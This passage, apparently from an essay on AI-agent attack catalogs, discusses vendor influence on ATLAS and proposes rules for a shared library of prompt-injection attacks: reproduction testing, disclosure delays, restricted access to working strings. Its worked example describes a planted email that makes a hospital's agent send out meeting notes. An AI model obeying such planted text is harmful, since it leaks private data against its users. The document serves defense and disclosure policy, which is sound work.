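Security vendors gain commercially from what a catalog contains. Zenity, which helped write ATLAS's techniques for agents, tells potential customers that alignment with such frameworks is becoming a "procurement signal". Suppose buyers compare products by the share of listed techniques each detects, and two products each detect 60 of 100. If one vendor gets 14 techniques added that only its own product detects, its score rises to 74 of 114, or 65%, and its rival's falls to 53%, even though neither product has changed.

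The argument for accepting contributions from vendors is that they supply much of the data. They watch many customers' agents, so they see attacks that no single hospital would, and they pay researchers to write them up. Without Zenity's help, ATLAS would probably have covered agents later or less thoroughly. A contributor with a commercial interest can also be right. One of Zenity's techniques came from a publicly documented backdoor that used an OpenAI service to pass commands to infected computers, so anyone can check the evidence.

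This reply is a convincing reason to accept vendors' contributions, but not to let vendors approve them. Secure AI's membership gives some protection because it includes buyers, who have no reason to inflate the list. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, five are banks, one runs hospitals, and only four are mainly security vendors. Attacks that vendors leave out are a harder problem, because reviewers can check only the entries that exist. A curator could look for missing attacks by comparing the catalog with reports of real incidents.

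### Rules for a hypothetical library

Suppose several hospitals, software firms and universities want to start a library of attacks on AI agents, with a public part and a members' part. The rules below draw on evidence where it exists, but no study has tested them as a set, and most of the exact numbers are judgment calls.

1. **Admission.** Anyone may submit an attack through a short private form, under their name or anonymously. Effort appears to have discouraged contributions to both the Swiss sharing center and Automated Indicator Sharing. Allowing anonymity is a judgment about what a hospital's lawyers would accept.

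2. **Review.** Staff run each attack up to 150 times on an isolated computer, so that they rarely miss one that works in 2% of attempts. A person reads every apparent success. Two reviewers then have to approve the entry, and neither may work for a company that sells a defense against the attack. Reports that staff can't reproduce go in with a lower evidence grade. The strong record of monitors who answer to users supports choosing reviewers from among the members, but the number two is judgment.

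3. **Level of detail.** The public part contains the target behavior, the technique, the way the text reaches the agent, possible defenses, and harmless texts that look similar. Working strings stay in the members' part. In the Arena, proven strings helped far more than knowing the best strategy, and filters trained without suitable harmless texts tend to block legitimate requests. The library doesn't distribute automated attack generators at all. That is a judgment, based on how much automation helped the espionage group that used Claude Code.

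4. **Delay.** Affected developers and members get the string immediately. The technique becomes public after 90 days, or at once if attackers are already using it. The string becomes public only when 3,000 tries on every affected model, including open-weight ones, produce no success. If the true rate were 0.1%, such a run would happen only about 5% of the time. Studies of software flaws support giving defenders a head start, since immediate publication brought attacks forward. The 90 days and the 0.1% are judgment.

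5. **Expiry.** Staff retest every string twice a year and label those that no longer work, but keep them for people who run older models. The Arena rerun suggests that results can go out of date with a single new model. Decisions to withhold an entry expire after a year unless the reviewers renew them. Both intervals are judgment.

6. **Access.** Reading the public part requires no account. Members prove their identity and see only the strings that work on systems they run or develop, which limits what any one leak can reveal. The Arena's organizers used a similar rule for AI labs, and extending it to small firms and independent researchers is a judgment that their repairs are worth the added risk of leaks.

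7. **Appeal.** A contributor may contest a rejection, and a vendor may contest an entry. Three members with no commercial interest decide within 14 days, and a contested public entry stays up with a note. Disputes were cheap to settle in most of Ostrom-style successes, and the Ray case shows what can happen when an argument keeps a weakness off a list. The panel and the deadline are judgment.

8. **Funding.** Members pay according to their size, no funder pays more than 20% of the budget, and funders have no vote on individual entries. The library also keeps 20% of a year's budget in reserve, so it could lose its largest funder and still run for a year. If it closes, a university archive takes the public part, and a government institute takes the strings or the curator deletes them. Automated Indicator Sharing shrank sharply when one large supplier of data left, which is a reason to avoid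 depending on one funder too, but this rule is mostly judgment.

Suppose a hospital reports on March 1 that a planted email made its agent send out meeting notes. Staff reproduce the attack in 6 of 150 tries. By March 10 the agent's developer and the other members who use the agent have the string, and they turn off automatic sending to outside addresses. The technique becomes public in June. In September the developer releases an update, and the attack fails 150 times in a row. Because 150 failures aren't enough to release the string, staff continue to 3,000 tries. The attack succeeds twice, so the string stays in the members' part of the library.

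But if a member leaks the string in April, waiting until June no longer protects anyone. The curator publishes the technique and the defenses that day, so hospitals outside the library can turn off automatic sending too.
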